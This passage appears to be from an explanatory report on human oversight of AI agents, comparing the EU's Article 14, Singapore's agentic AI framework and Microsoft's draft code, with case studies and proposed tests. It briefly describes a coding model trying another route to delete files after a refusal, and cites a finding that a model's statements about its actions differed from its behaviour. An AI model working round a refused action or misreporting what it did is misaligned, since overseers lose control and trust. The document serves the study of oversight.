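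Another case study shows how much depends on a deployer's judgement. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not touch the other 10%, which include security changes. Someone audits a sample of the automatic cases every two weeks. Dayos places access requests in the automatic group because it considers them fully reversible. The company can withdraw access it gave to the wrong person, but it can't recover data that the person has already copied. Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence costs but gives no error rate.

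**Staged release.** The framework suggests limiting a release by user, by tool or by the systems the agent can reach. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did all three with coding agents. It began in October 2025 with its own staff, on low-risk systems, and blocked connections to outside tools. It is now extending access to other agencies, and will later include contractors, with a list of approved tools. After the first phase, GovTech also let users run some commands in a sandbox without approval, to reduce the load on reviewers. Because GovTech both added users and removed some approval prompts, either change could be the cause of a later rise in incidents.

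### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct covers the models Microsoft develops itself. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* reports that a model must fail a task rather than break one of the code's rules to finish it. Suppose the shop's disk is full and the only way to free space is to delete files, which the shop forbids. A model that followed the code would stop and report that checkout was still slow. The model in Claude Code, by comparison, typically tries another approach after an action is refused, which might be another way to delete the files.

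Any violation of Microsoft's draft AI code counts as a failure, according to Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control*. The rules therefore work like policy constraints rather than penalties on a score. Models must also accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within their authorised scope, and use only the access a task needs. Expansión's *Microsoft pone límite a sus futuros modelos de IA* (2026) adds that autonomous work must have an agreed end point, after which the model needs new authorisation to continue. If the agreed end point is passing the tests, for example, a coding model that kept working afterwards would break the rule.

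Operators and users can't override the code's requirements on human control, but Microsoft intends to instil those requirements through training, which can't guarantee compliance. NDTV Profit's *Microsoft Publishes 'Humanist AI' Code Of Conduct As Superintelligence Looms* reports that Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and acknowledges that models may behave differently in ambiguous or new situations. A deployer would still need a harness that blocks forbidden actions. The code has had no effect on current models because Microsoft has not yet trained any on it. A revised version is due before the end of 2026 and will guide development from 2027, according to WAM's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026).

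| | Article 14 | Singapore's framework | Microsoft's draft code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval points | Two people for biometric matches | High-stakes, irreversible and unusual actions | Continuing past the agreed end |
| Limits on actions | No list, but people must be able to override and stop | Least privilege, preferably in software | Absolute bans, least privilege, no widening of scope |
| Staged release | Not mentioned | By user, tool and system | Reviews before and after deployment |
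| Status in December 2026 | Applies from December 2027 at the earliest | Voluntary | Draft |

### Which requirements can someone test?

A requirement is testable if two inspectors who examined the same system would reach the same verdict. Several of these requirements come close:

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The system halts in a safe state (Article 14) | Stop the agent at random points in 50 tasks and inspect what it leaves behind |
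| The system refuses when no reviewer is reachable (Singapore) | Disconnect the approval service and request a payment |
| The model stops at the agreed end (Microsoft) | Search the logs for later actions |
| The model fails a task instead of breaking a rule (Microsoft) | Mix tasks that have no permitted solution with similar ones that do |

The last test needs both kinds of task, because a model that gave up on everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

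Knovel Engineering, a consultancy, ran a test of this type on an agent at the property company City Developments Limited. According to IMDA, the testers checked whether the agent respected each user's access rights, using seven accounts with different rights and four areas of data, which gave 28 combinations. From accounts without access, they asked increasingly indirect questions and compared the answers with those that authorised accounts received. For example, a property employee's account asked about a hotel's revenue.

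Other requirements use terms that are not measurable. Article 14 calls for "effective" oversight and measures "commensurate" with the risk, and Singapore's framework calls for "meaningful" oversight and a "tolerable" level of remaining risk. A company could meet such requirements on paper with a reviewer who approves everything. Future standards could set a number instead, for example by requiring reviewers to catch at least 90% of planted dangerous requests. Catching 29 in a row would show with 95% confidence that a reviewer met that threshold, by the same calculation as for an agent's clean runs. The planted requests would have to be as rare as real ones, or reviewers would be unusually alert during the test.

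Microsoft asked the public where its language is "too loose to evaluate", according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. It is also preparing tests of 15 behaviours, which it divides into smaller traits that a grader can score. InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026) reports that the published examples are synthetic conversations. Conversations can't fully test an agent, because a model's statements about an action may differ from its behaviour, as Järviniemi and colleagues found with Mythos 5. One example checks whether a model stops a file transfer without undoing the completed steps on its own initiative. Under Article 14, a high-risk system might have to undo those steps to reach a safe state. A system can meet both requirements if the harness or a person undoes the steps.

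### Fixed minimums or the deployer's choice

The EU has set legal duties that every provider of a high-risk system must meet. One argument for such minimums is that deployers don't bear all the harm their agents cause. In the earlier case of a possible $10,000 loss, a $2 question and a perfect reviewer, asking is worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 0.02%. If customers bear 90% of the loss, the shop's share is $1,000, and asking is worthwhile for the shop only above 0.2%. Between those two figures, a shop that considered only its own costs would let the agent act when it should ask. Competition can add to the problem, since a company that requires more approvals works more slowly than its rivals. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was time for AI companies to coordinate on control, though he was not calling for a legal minimum.

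Singapore lets deployers choose the values of these settings. *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, by Rahmat Lim & Partners, describes the country's approach as guardrails that leave space for innovation, and IMDA argues that continuous human oversight of every agent becomes impractical at scale. Differences between model judges are a reason to leave numerical values open, since a legal quality threshold of 0.8 would be strict for some deployers and lenient for others.

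The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the timing of government action as an evidence dilemma. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report makes no policy recommendations.

The disagreement is narrower than it appears, because Article 14 also leaves most values open and fixes only what people must be able to do. Such rules don't depend on how a judge scores or which model an agent uses. A law could require a working stop control, a record of every loosened setting and authorisation for irreversible actions without setting a quality threshold. The number of approvals would depend on how broadly the law defined the actions that need them. In Anthropic's sample, approving every irreversible action would mean only about eight prompts per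 1,000 tool calls. Requiring approval for every change an agent makes would produce far more prompts and risk approval fatigue.
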